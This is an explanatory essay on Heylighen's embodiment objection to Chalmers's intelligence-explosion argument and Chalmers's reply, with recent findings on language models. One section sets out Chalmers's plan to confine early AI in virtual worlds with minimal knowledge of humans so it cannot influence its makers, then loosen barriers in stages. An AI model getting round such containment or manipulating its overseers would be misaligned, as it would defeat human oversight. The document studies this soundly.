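# Heylighen's embodiment objection to the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers's reply

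## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that such an explosion will probably produce machines far more intelligent than any human within centuries, unless something stops people or machines from building them. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence is rooted in a body's rich interaction with the outside world, so it could not arise in an AI shut inside a computer. Chalmers replied the same year that an AI can have a robotic or simulated body.

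The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's article and then two special issues of responses, guest-edited by Uziel Awret (*Introduction*, 2012). In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 contributions, from philosophers, AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist and others. He judged about four to be wholeheartedly for the idea of an intelligence explosion and about seven, including Heylighen's, to be wholeheartedly against it.

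Chalmers's argument builds on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore surpass them at designing machines, and could build a machine better than itself. Chalmers broke this reasoning into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He calls the explosion "the singularity" and distinguishes it from a gain in speed, because he does not count a system as more intelligent if it only runs faster.

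### The premises and their qualifications

By AI, Chalmers means artificial intelligence at least as great as an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With those labels the argument runs:

1. Equivalence premise: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
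2. Extension premise: if there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will come soon after.
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will come soon after that.
4. Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these spans to be conservative, and his argument does not depend on the exact figures. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The heads of AI laboratories now speak of years. In a January 2026 discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of human-level cognition by the end of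 the decade.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war and a decision to ban the research. The definition doesn't cover everything that could prevent a singularity. If it did, Chalmers's conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is blurry, because it can be unclear whether unfavourable circumstances keep a system from using a capacity or show that it never had the capacity. A shortage of resources could count as either. He thought this would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters more for an objection like Heylighen's, since the lack of a body might be an unfavourable circumstance or might mean that the machine never had the capacity.

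### Why there should be AI at all

Chalmers has two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Biology suggests that every other organ is a machine in this sense. The argument then claims that people will before long be able to emulate the brain by simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. In support, Chalmers holds that a simulation can approximate the physics of any machine as closely as one likes, and he points to steady progress in understanding biological systems. An emulation that behaves roughly as a human does is AI, so the argument concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

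Several well-known critics of AI would reject some step in this argument. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had each argued, on different grounds, that the mind does something no conventional computer program can do. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require a conventional program, or even a computer. If the brain uses some unusual quantum process, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build an artificial system that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. Machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had understanding or consciousness.

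Given that stipulation, an objection can succeed only if it names something the machine would fail to do. A critic who thinks a disembodied machine would lack real understanding, but grants that it would solve every problem a person can solve, has not challenged the argument.

Awret reads Heylighen as rejecting the first two steps of the emulation argument, on the ground that the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. This threatens the second step more clearly than the first. A brain may depend on its surroundings at every moment and still consist of parts that obey laws, but that dependence makes it doubtful that copying the brain alone would copy the behaviour.

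The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. One objection is that evolution needed an enormously complex history or extraordinary luck. By 2012 Chalmers had come to give both worries some weight. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had pressed the point about complexity, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a subtler one about luck. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

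### From AI to AI+

The extension premise rests on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. If such a method produces AI, further work on it will produce AI+. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

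Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either. Past a certain point, making a copy of a brain more faithful does not make it more intelligent than the original. The method Chalmers relies on most to reach AI therefore does not by itself lead beyond it. He argues that emulations would speed up the search for something better. They could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, researchers could modify them, and studying them would teach us a good deal about how thinking works. He also expects that direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution would be extendible if any of them produced AI, although he doubts that direct programming will succeed. His description of machine learning already includes some kind of outside world, in which an initial system and a learning algorithm lead to AI when they meet "the right sort of environment".

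Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans have reached the limit of possible intelligence, or a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. His main reason is that it would be odd if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

Enhancing people could also lead to AI+. Genetics, drugs, surgery or implants might enhance brains. A more sophisticated environment might do so too, by creating what Chalmers and Andy Clark had earlier called an "extended mind". Chalmers counts a system as artificial if its thinking depends on nonbiological components, so a person extended far enough by technology would be AI+. Awret noted that this is close to Heylighen's own alternative, in which superhuman intelligence emerges from a network of humans, computers and other technologies that Heylighen calls the Global Brain. However, Chalmers expects such enhancement to be at best a first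 stage, because a biological core is slow and its architecture may impose limits.

### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supports the amplification premise with a sequence of systems. AI(1) is the first AI+, AI(0) is its creator, which may be a human, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AI(n+1), is defined as one that AI(n) created and that exceeds AI(n) in intelligence by at least δ. The argument is by mathematical induction. If there is AI+, there is an AI(1). If there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1). If the sequence continues, it eventually reaches AI++.

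Because δ is fixed, the steps cannot shrink toward zero, so the remaining question is whether each system can build the next. Here Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, but says it needs to hold only for some class of systems that people can start building, and only for perhaps a hundred steps, if a hundred steps of size δ add up to superintelligence. Treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence ensures that enough steps will add up. The "soon after" in the premise is supported separately by the expectation that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

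Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the thesis. He points out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The example illustrates how a small difference in ability can have large effects, but it does not measure how those effects change over many generations. Chalmers said in 2012 that his case may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. David Thorstad later addressed the question of growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but still finds that Chalmers has not justified the sustained, accelerating growth that an explosion would require.

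### The argument without the word "intelligence"

This argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between very different systems, which many researchers doubt. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of two capacities. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is a capacity that we care about and that rises when G rises far enough. Intelligence is both G and H in the original version, but in the new one G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

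Suppose people can build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. If G is self-amplifying, the best programmer that system can build will be at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can build, and hence at least 1.1 times as good as the system itself. After n generations, G will be at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, so it will exceed 100 times that level by the 49th generation. The link between G and H can be looser, as long as for any level of H some level of G guarantees it. Chalmers also allows G to bring only the ability to *create* systems with H. For example, greater skill at design may do little for a designer's own happiness, but it might well help in designing happy systems.

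Denying that general intelligence exists therefore does not defeat the argument. The more pressing question is which capacities are correlated. Chalmers thinks a capacity for science is a better candidate for H than a capacity for happiness, but he leaves the extent of the correlations open. The demand for embodiment also applies differently to this version, since writing programs seems to require much less of a body than many of the abilities one would want H to stand for.

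Chalmers groups the possible obstacles to an explosion by which part of this scheme fails. Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans may already be near the upper limit, they may be unable to build anything better than themselves, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. With a correlation obstacle, some capacity does explode but doesn't increase any other capacity we care about, as when programs keep getting better at writing programs but not at science. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters already mentioned. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and others are motivational, as when people or machines decide against building a successor. Chalmers thought the motivational ones were the most likely to stop an explosion.

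### Virtual worlds as a safety measure

Later in the article, Chalmers discusses how people might make an intelligence explosion go well. Among other things, he proposes creating the first AI and AI+ systems in virtual worlds, computer simulations in which an AI can perceive and act. A machine with a physical body would share our space and energy and could harm us directly, whereas the makers of a machine in a virtual world could study it first. He adds that the system should receive as little information as possible about humans, since a superintelligence that understood its makers could influence them. He concedes that perfect isolation cannot be achieved and would be pointless anyway, because a system that affected no one would be useless. He still considers this approach safer for early systems than building AI in physical form.

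Chalmers acknowledges that an AI in a virtual world can be no faster or more capable than the computer running it allows. Simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous processing power. A less demanding design gives the world a simple physics and runs the agents' minds as separate processes, as virtual worlds often do already. But the agents would then find no brains when they examined their own bodies, and would have trouble improving their own thinking unless their makers gave them special access to it. Chalmers concludes that an explosion inside a virtual world may not get very far, at least while computing power is scarce. He does not mind this, because it would leave time to inspect the early systems. If they proved benign, people could relax the barriers in stages, first allowing some communication and later connecting the systems to bodies in our world.

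None of the three premises depends on this plan, so the argument would stand even if developers ignored the safety advice. The emulation and evolutionary arguments are about whether people can make AI, not where it would operate. An extendible method is one that people can improve, whether the resulting AI controls a robot or runs in a simulation. The proportionality thesis relates intelligence to design ability and includes no condition about isolation. If developers followed the advice and the explosion stalled for lack of computing power or outside contact, they would have held it back by choice, which Chalmers already counts as a defeater. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that the obstacle remains for AI systems that are not confined in this way.

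## Heylighen's claim that intelligence needs a body in the world

Heylighen's objection comes from embodied and situated cognition, the view that intelligence arises from the continuous interaction of brain, body and surroundings. Its supporters reject an older picture in which the senses deliver a description of the world, the brain works out a plan by manipulating symbols, and the muscles carry it out. A fielder, for example, can catch a ball without calculating where it will land, by adjusting their running speed so that the ball appears to climb at a steady rate. "Embodied" refers to the body's part in intelligence, and "situated" to the part played by the surroundings, as when someone does long multiplication on paper to avoid having to remember all the figures.

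On this view, emulating the fielder's brain would not be enough, because even a perfect copy would need eyes, legs and a ball to make a catch.

### The argument in steps

Heylighen compares an AI inside a computer to a brain in a vat, meaning a brain kept alive without its body. Set out in steps, his argument runs:

1. Brains evolved to control action. Animals need nervous systems because they have to move about, find food and avoid danger, and abstract thought came late.
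2. Intelligence is a continuing process of adaptation. An animal acts, senses what happened and corrects itself, through high-bandwidth feedback that carries a great deal of information in both directions at every moment.
3. An AI confined to a virtual world has no sensors, no effectors (the parts, such as limbs, with which a system acts) and no real world to act on.
4. So such an AI cannot be intelligent in this sense.

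Step 1 supports step 2 less than it may seem to. An organ can have uses other than the one it evolved for. For example, people use brains that evolved for movement to prove theorems while sitting still.

The conclusion also depends on defining intelligence as the process in step 2, whereas Chalmers had defined it by a system's outputs. To refute him, Heylighen needs the further premise that a system without this kind of interaction will fail to produce the outputs of an intelligent one. That premise is empirical, and Heylighen supported it with examples from AI as of 2012.

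### Cyc, Watson and the robots

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Its staff write down everyday facts by hand in a logical notation. After almost three decades, this work had produced nothing close to general intelligence, and Heylighen took this as a sign that programmers cannot give a machine what a person learns by living in the world. But the failure is stronger evidence against hand-coding, which Chalmers also distrusted, than against disembodied machines in general, because machine learning doesn't require anyone to enter the facts one by one.

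IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, drew its answers from a large store of documents. Heylighen pointed out that the knowledge in them came from millions of people, who had acquired it by interacting with the world. He was right about the source, but Watson won using this second-hand knowledge, without a body of its own.

Heylighen put the robots of the time at about the level of insects, and he argued that a good body would be very hard to engineer, since evolution took billions of years to produce ours. This argument extends his objection to AI systems not confined to a virtual world. However, it concerns only how difficult the task is, and Chalmers's timetable allows centuries for engineers who, unlike evolution, can plan ahead.

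In 2012, Chalmers replied that an AI can have a robotic or simulated body. He did not deny until later that intelligence needs some kind of body.

### Does all thinking need a body, or only some?

The strong form of the claim that thinking needs a body or senses is that all thinking does, and the weak form is that some thinking does. The strong form would be enough for Heylighen's argument. If he relies on the weak form, he also has to show that the kinds of thinking that could drive an intelligence explosion, such as programming and scientific reasoning, need a body or senses.

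Chalmers argued against the strong thesis in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), an address he gave in January 2023. The version he attacks holds that a being can think only if it has at some time had the capacity to sense. He counts almost anything as sensing, including awareness of one's own body and any channel that takes in information from the environment. This broad definition makes the thesis easier to satisfy and therefore harder to refute. He adds that his arguments work equally well if the thesis concerns the senses and movement together, which makes them relevant to Heylighen's claim.

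Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The idea goes back to the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers instead imagines an AI with no inputs or outputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he argues that we should accept it as possible unless we find a specific reason not to.

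One such reason would be a hidden feature of thinking that ties it to the senses or the body. Chalmers considers several candidates and finds only the weak version of each plausible. The concept *red* probably involves sensory representation, but there is much less reason to think that *two* does. Arithmetic may require mental action, but it hardly requires the ability to move one's limbs. He treats the extended mind the same way. His and Clark's original argument for it assumed that some thinking does not extend into the environment.

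Chalmers presents this as a brisk overview, not a decisive argument, and a critic who distrusts conceivability arguments will want more than a coherent story about a machine that proves theorems. The argument also does not explain how to build a pure thinker. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Heylighen could therefore be right about how human intelligence develops but wrong about what intelligence in general requires.

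### What a mind without senses would lack

A pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could do arithmetic and logic, think *I think, therefore I am*, and form abstract hypotheses about the outside world, such as that certain quantities are related by certain laws. It could not fully grasp the concepts *red* or *loud*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might describe a person with certain characteristics, but it could not think about Barack Obama as we do, because it has no connection to him. Its idea of space would be largely mathematical.

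Language would remove some of these limits. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which can take in and produce text but has no other senses. He thinks this is the best parallel for a language model, though he does not claim that language models think. A pure thinker/talker could learn about Obama much as people learn about him from newspapers, because the name connects it to him through a community of speakers. Its understanding of *red* would remain partial, like that of a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Its grasp of concepts of bodily action, such as *dancing*, would also be partial.

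Proving theorems and writing programs seem to require little of what a pure thinker/talker lacks, while teaching someone to dance would require a good deal of it. If the weak thesis is true, Heylighen has to show that designing more intelligent systems is more like teaching dance than proving theorems. The evolutionary origin of brains does not show this, and the answer may differ between tasks such as writing better software and running a chip factory.

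### His predictions and the record

Heylighen also predicted that an AI given its knowledge as data would be, at best, a sophisticated expert system, a program that applies stored specialist knowledge to questions in a particular field. He considered it fanciful that such a system could learn human psychology well enough to sway people. Large language models, which learn mostly by predicting human-written text, are close enough to what Heylighen had in mind to test both predictions.

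#### What the models learn about words

The findings most favourable to Heylighen concern the concepts that language models learn. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on seven qualities with no direct reference to the senses or movement, such as how exciting or abstract they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, then checked whether a model agreed with a person as closely as two people agreed with each other.

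| Kind of quality | Comparisons in which the model showed no sign of agreeing less than a person would |
|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, whose training included images, had all six of the sensory and motor successes. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained only on text, had none. Gemini was trained on images too and also had none, so image training did not guarantee success. Still, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities that people associate most closely with sight. The companies disclose too little about their models to rule out other causes.

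This gap is roughly where the weak thesis predicts it. But a model that misjudges how much people use their torsos to experience a flower may still reason well about flowers. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image input got similar marks on law school exams and other standardised tests. The models that Xu and colleagues tested also date from 2023, and later work suggests that developers can narrow the gap without giving a model a body.

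In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini extra training on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities among words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's match with people on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345. A version trained on questions and answers improved much less at giving ratings, so the models may have learned something closer to a skill at rating words than a general understanding of bodily experience.

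#### Persuasion

Heylighen's prediction about persuasion has turned out to be wrong, at least for conversations in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

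In the last experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models may not have done this by understanding psychology. Their advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, that number fell to about 12, and the AI only tied with elite debaters who had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in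 the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a data-fed machine could not sway people.

#### Mathematics

In 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all the zeros of the function that bear on the primes lie on a single line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis in that attempt, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

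Claude began with 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. The resulting proof combined earlier work by several mathematicians to reach a bound that none of them had.

A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who also works at Anthropic, released 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge made it with Claude, which needed months of expert guidance, according to press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked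 in Lean*. Sumner's experiment is therefore better evidence of what the model could do without an expert to steer it.

An expert system applies knowledge that others have put into it, and these results go well beyond that. They provide less evidence about the weak thesis, because mathematics is the field in which thought without a body was always most plausible. Heylighen could also point out that Claude worked by trying things and correcting its mistakes, much as step 2 of his argument requires. But Claude had no body and got its feedback from computer programs.

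### Borrowed experience

The best defence of Heylighen's position extends what he said about Watson. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies. A model can learn about burns, for example, from someone whoburned a hand on a stove and described it. Developers also refine models with feedback from people, and Xu and colleagues note that this feedback could bring in knowledge that does not come from language. On this account, a language model is not a brain in a vat, because it always depends on the experience of embodied people.

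The record fits this account fairly well. Claude's bound drew on decades of published mathematics. Torres summarises coverage in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument for the full hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The models' weakness on movement also makes sense, since people may describe movements less often than sights or sounds. Learning from text is also an inefficient substitute for living in the world. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 relied on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Even Chalmers allows that a model trained on text about the senses has an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

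But on this defence, experience can be inherited as text, so the system that thinks need not be the one that had the experience. Heylighen's requirement is then only that somebody, at some time, had a body and senses. Any AI that people build can meet it, because its makers have bodies and can give it what they and others have written. People rely on the same kind of inheritance when they read about a place they have never visited.

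The requirement is still a problem for Chalmers's safety proposal. An AI that developed in a virtual world, knowing almost nothing about humans, would have no body in our world and very few human records to learn from. The success of language models is poor evidence that such an AI would become intelligent, because language models learned from those records.

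## Chalmers's reply: robot bodies and simulated surroundings

Chalmers answered the embodiment objection in two short paragraphs of his 2012 reply, where he grouped Heylighen with two other critics. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn feared that it would lack culture, and Heylighen feared that it would lack a body. Chalmers read all three as holding that intelligence involves more than processing information.

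Chalmers replied that nothing in his argument equates the two. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" in the argument. Emulating a brain would then give machines human-level understanding, extendible methods would take them beyond that level, and systems that understood more could create systems that understood still more.

Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, AI "can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could emulate a brain along with its physical and cultural environment. He conceded that this emulation may take more resources than emulating the brain alone, but thought the arguments otherwise still held.

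Redefining intelligence works better for understanding than for practical skill. Suppose intelligence is the kind of skill a dancer has. Emulation might still produce machines that dance as well as people do, but an intelligence explosion also requires better dancers to be better at creating dancers. A good dancer is usually no better than other people at building a robot that dances.

Chalmers also complained that Heylighen was one of four sceptics who expressed doubts "without really engaging these arguments". This is mostly fair, since Heylighen never says which premise is false. But Chalmers also passes over a good deal with the word "simply", and he did not re-examine his premises in light of embodiment.

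### Emulating a person and their surroundings

Extended to the whole system, the emulation argument runs:

1. A human brain, its body and its surroundings together make up a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this larger machine.
3. If they do, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Anyone who accepts that the brain and the other organs are machines in Chalmers's sense, with parts that obey laws, will find Step 1 hard to deny. Heylighen's claim that the brain is inseparable from its surroundings doesn't count against this version, because the machine now includes the surroundings.

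Step 2 now requires much more. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, worked out what a real vat would need to keep a brain working normally. The blood supply to each region would have to rise and fall with the activity of the neurons there. The brain would need a way to control its blood sugar, which it normally does partly through adrenal hormones. For the brain to see, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes. Because the brain's needs depend on what it is doing, the vat must respond to the brain and let the brain regulate it. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body.

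An emulation would have to include much of this, at least as far as it affects behaviour. But everything on the list is a physical process, and Chalmers's reason for thinking that people can simulate a brain also applies to glands and blood vessels. So the list adds to what an emulation must simulate, but it doesn't show that step 2 is false.

It is less clear how much of the surroundings to include. A person's culture consists largely of other people, whose brains would also need to be emulated. Emulating a village of 100 people would take about 100 times as much computing as emulating one person. However, the villagers could be one another's social surroundings, so the result would be 100 AIs, and the computing needed for each would hardly change. The physical surroundings can be simulated in less detail. A simulated fielder needs a ball that falls realistically, but the ball's individual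 atoms do not need to be simulated. The simulation also does not have to match any real place, since Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of human behaviour.

How accurate the body and surroundings must be also depends on the age of the person being emulated. Cosmelli and Thompson describe experiments in which infant ferrets heard sounds as if through the ears of adult animals. The results suggested that how the developing brain represents the position of sounds depends on the growth of the ears. In other research, muscle twitches during sleep helped adapt the connections in the spinal cord to the body. An emulated infant would therefore need a body accurate enough to guide its development. An emulated adult's brain would already have developed, so it would need only a body and surroundings good enough to keep it working. Such an adult would owe its intelligence to a real childhood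 in a real body, as Heylighen could point out, but the argument does not depend on where the intelligence came from.

Step 3 holds if behaviour inside a simulation counts as behaviour. A proof or a program written in a simulation is just as good outside it, but a surgeon trained on simulated patients will be good with real ones only to the extent that the simulation was accurate.

### How long a body would take

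The dispute over the equivalence premise, which says that there will be AI within centuries, is mostly about time. Heylighen thought that engineers could not match a living body in the foreseeable future. Chalmers gave a timetable in reply to Plotnitsky, who had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. He expected that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how these change. He allowed another century for anything else in the brain that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a further century after that for the body and its interactions with the environment.

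That puts the target at about 2300. Chalmers admitted that these estimates were rough guesses, and he gave no separate argument for the last one. Still, the two men may not disagree about these dates, since nobody in 2012 could foresee the engineering of 2300.

Emulating a human body may take more than one century. Cosmelli and Thompson quote biologists who modelled how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds and concluded that the muscles and other structures outside the central nervous system can be as complex as the system itself. If a human body is as hard to emulate as a human brain, it would take nearly two centuries at Chalmers's rate of progress. That would move the target to about 2400, which is still within centuries. To defeat the premise, Heylighen would have to show that bodies are far harder to emulate than brains, or impossible to engineer. The fact that robots were clumsy in 2012 does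 not show this, and a robot need not copy the human body anyway.

### Would the later steps still come "soon after"?

The extension and amplification premises are more vulnerable to Heylighen's objection, because they allow only decades for each step. Chalmers partly relies here on faster hardware, which would speed up thought but not physical events such as a cup falling. If each new generation has to learn by handling objects, the speed of such events partly determines how long each step takes.

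To illustrate speed, Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. A fast enough mind might do the project's physics in a second, but it could not in that time build the factories that made the uranium and plutonium, or run them long enough to produce a bomb's worth.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation needs a 20-year upbringing in a robot body and that reaching superintelligence takes 100 generations, the number Chalmers uses as an example. The whole sequence would last 2,000 years. In a simulation running 100 times faster than real life, each upbringing would take about ten weeks, and the whole sequence would take 20 years.

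So "soon after" could still be right, but only if the simulation is both fast and accurate, and those demands compete for the same computing power. Developers who prefer robots can save time by copying what one machine has learned into the next, so that it does not start from infancy, and by having 1,000 robots practise at once. Copying helps less if the new machine has a very different body, and practising in parallel does not shorten a single experiment that takes a year.

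None of this applies to an AI that improves mainly by reasoning or writing software. It therefore threatens "soon after" only to the extent that the work has to happen in the physical world.

### If practical skill lags behind

Heylighen can put his point better using Chalmers's version of the argument without the word "intelligence". In that version, G is the self-amplifying capacity and H is the capacity we care about. If G is programming ability and H is practical competence, such as the ability to repair a boiler in an unfamiliar house, Heylighen can say that beyond some point more G brings no more H, because people acquire practical competence by handling things. Programming ability might then explode while the machines remained clumsy.

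This would be one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. But he has an answer, because the designer of a system with H need not have H. Engineers routinely build machines that do things the engineers cannot. Likewise, a machine that excelled at programming might write the software for a skilled robot without having the robot's skills.

Heylighen would then have to argue that a good designer of robots needs bodily experience of its own. A designer more obviously needs test results, and robots can run the tests for it. Testing physical machines takes time and breaks things, however, so the objection supports a lag between programming ability and practical competence better than it supports a permanent limit.

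### Bodies that keep themselves alive

Some defenders of embodiment think giving an AI a robot body does not answer their objection. Enactivists trace the mind to the way living things keep themselves alive, and they deny that attaching sensors and motors to a computer gives it the kind of body a mind needs.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that nothing can matter to a system unless it has a loop between sensing and acting, but that such a loop is not enough. A thermostat has this loop, since it senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off and senses the result, but its goal belongs to the people who designed and set it. Froese and Ziemke take the same view of a robot whose designers gave it inputs for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but saying that it wants a drink is only a figure of speech.

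Under their remedy, an artificial agent would need "constitutive autonomy", meaning roughly that it continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. It would also need adaptivity, the ability to regulate itself to stay alive when conditions change. Cosmelli and Thompson set a similar standard for their substitute body, which must control the flow of matter and energy through itself as well as its own sensing and acting. An ordinary robot with a battery does not meet this standard. A simulated body arguably doesn't either, because no actual matter flows through it.

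Chalmers can grant all of this, since he measures intelligence by what a system does. Cosmelli and Thompson's thesis is about what consciousness requires, and they do not claim that a system without a living body would behave less intelligently. Froese and Ziemke mainly want AI to help explain natural minds, and accept that the limitation they describe might not matter to an engineer. If people give a robot the goal of designing a better robot and it succeeds, the intelligence explosion can proceed whether or not the goal is the robot's own.

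The enactivists do have an argument about behaviour, however. Froese and Ziemke recall that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of embodied AI, found living things far more robust and flexible than any robot and suspected that researchers had missed some general truth about life. Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that organisms are flexible because the internal workings of their bodies let them solve problems with much less computation. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, add that engineers have struggled to build machines that respond to what is relevant in a given context. If animals get this ability from keeping themselves alive, a robot that does not do so will act less intelligently and score lower on Chalmers's measure.

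Language models have since weakened this argument, at least for work done in text. They are often good at picking out what matters in a long document or a large program, though they do nothing to keep themselves alive. The argument may still hold for robots, but Stapleton's point concerns how much computation a task takes, and developers can buy more. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss a proposal to build artificial agents with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting. This is a more demanding version of Chalmers's advice to build embodiment in.

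The biology behind the rejoinder is also open to dispute. *Living systems*, a critique of enactivism, argues that the dynamic relationship between organisms and their environments does not justify enactivists' talk of purposes. If that is right, enactivists need another reason to say that an animal has its own goals and a robot does not.

### Generated worlds in 2026

Developers can now generate simulated surroundings on demand with a world model, an AI system that produces a scene moment by moment in response to what a user or an agent does. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which builds a scene from a written description and runs it in real time at 24 frames a second. In *Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, its developers describe the model as a way to train AI agents in an unlimited range of simulated environments.

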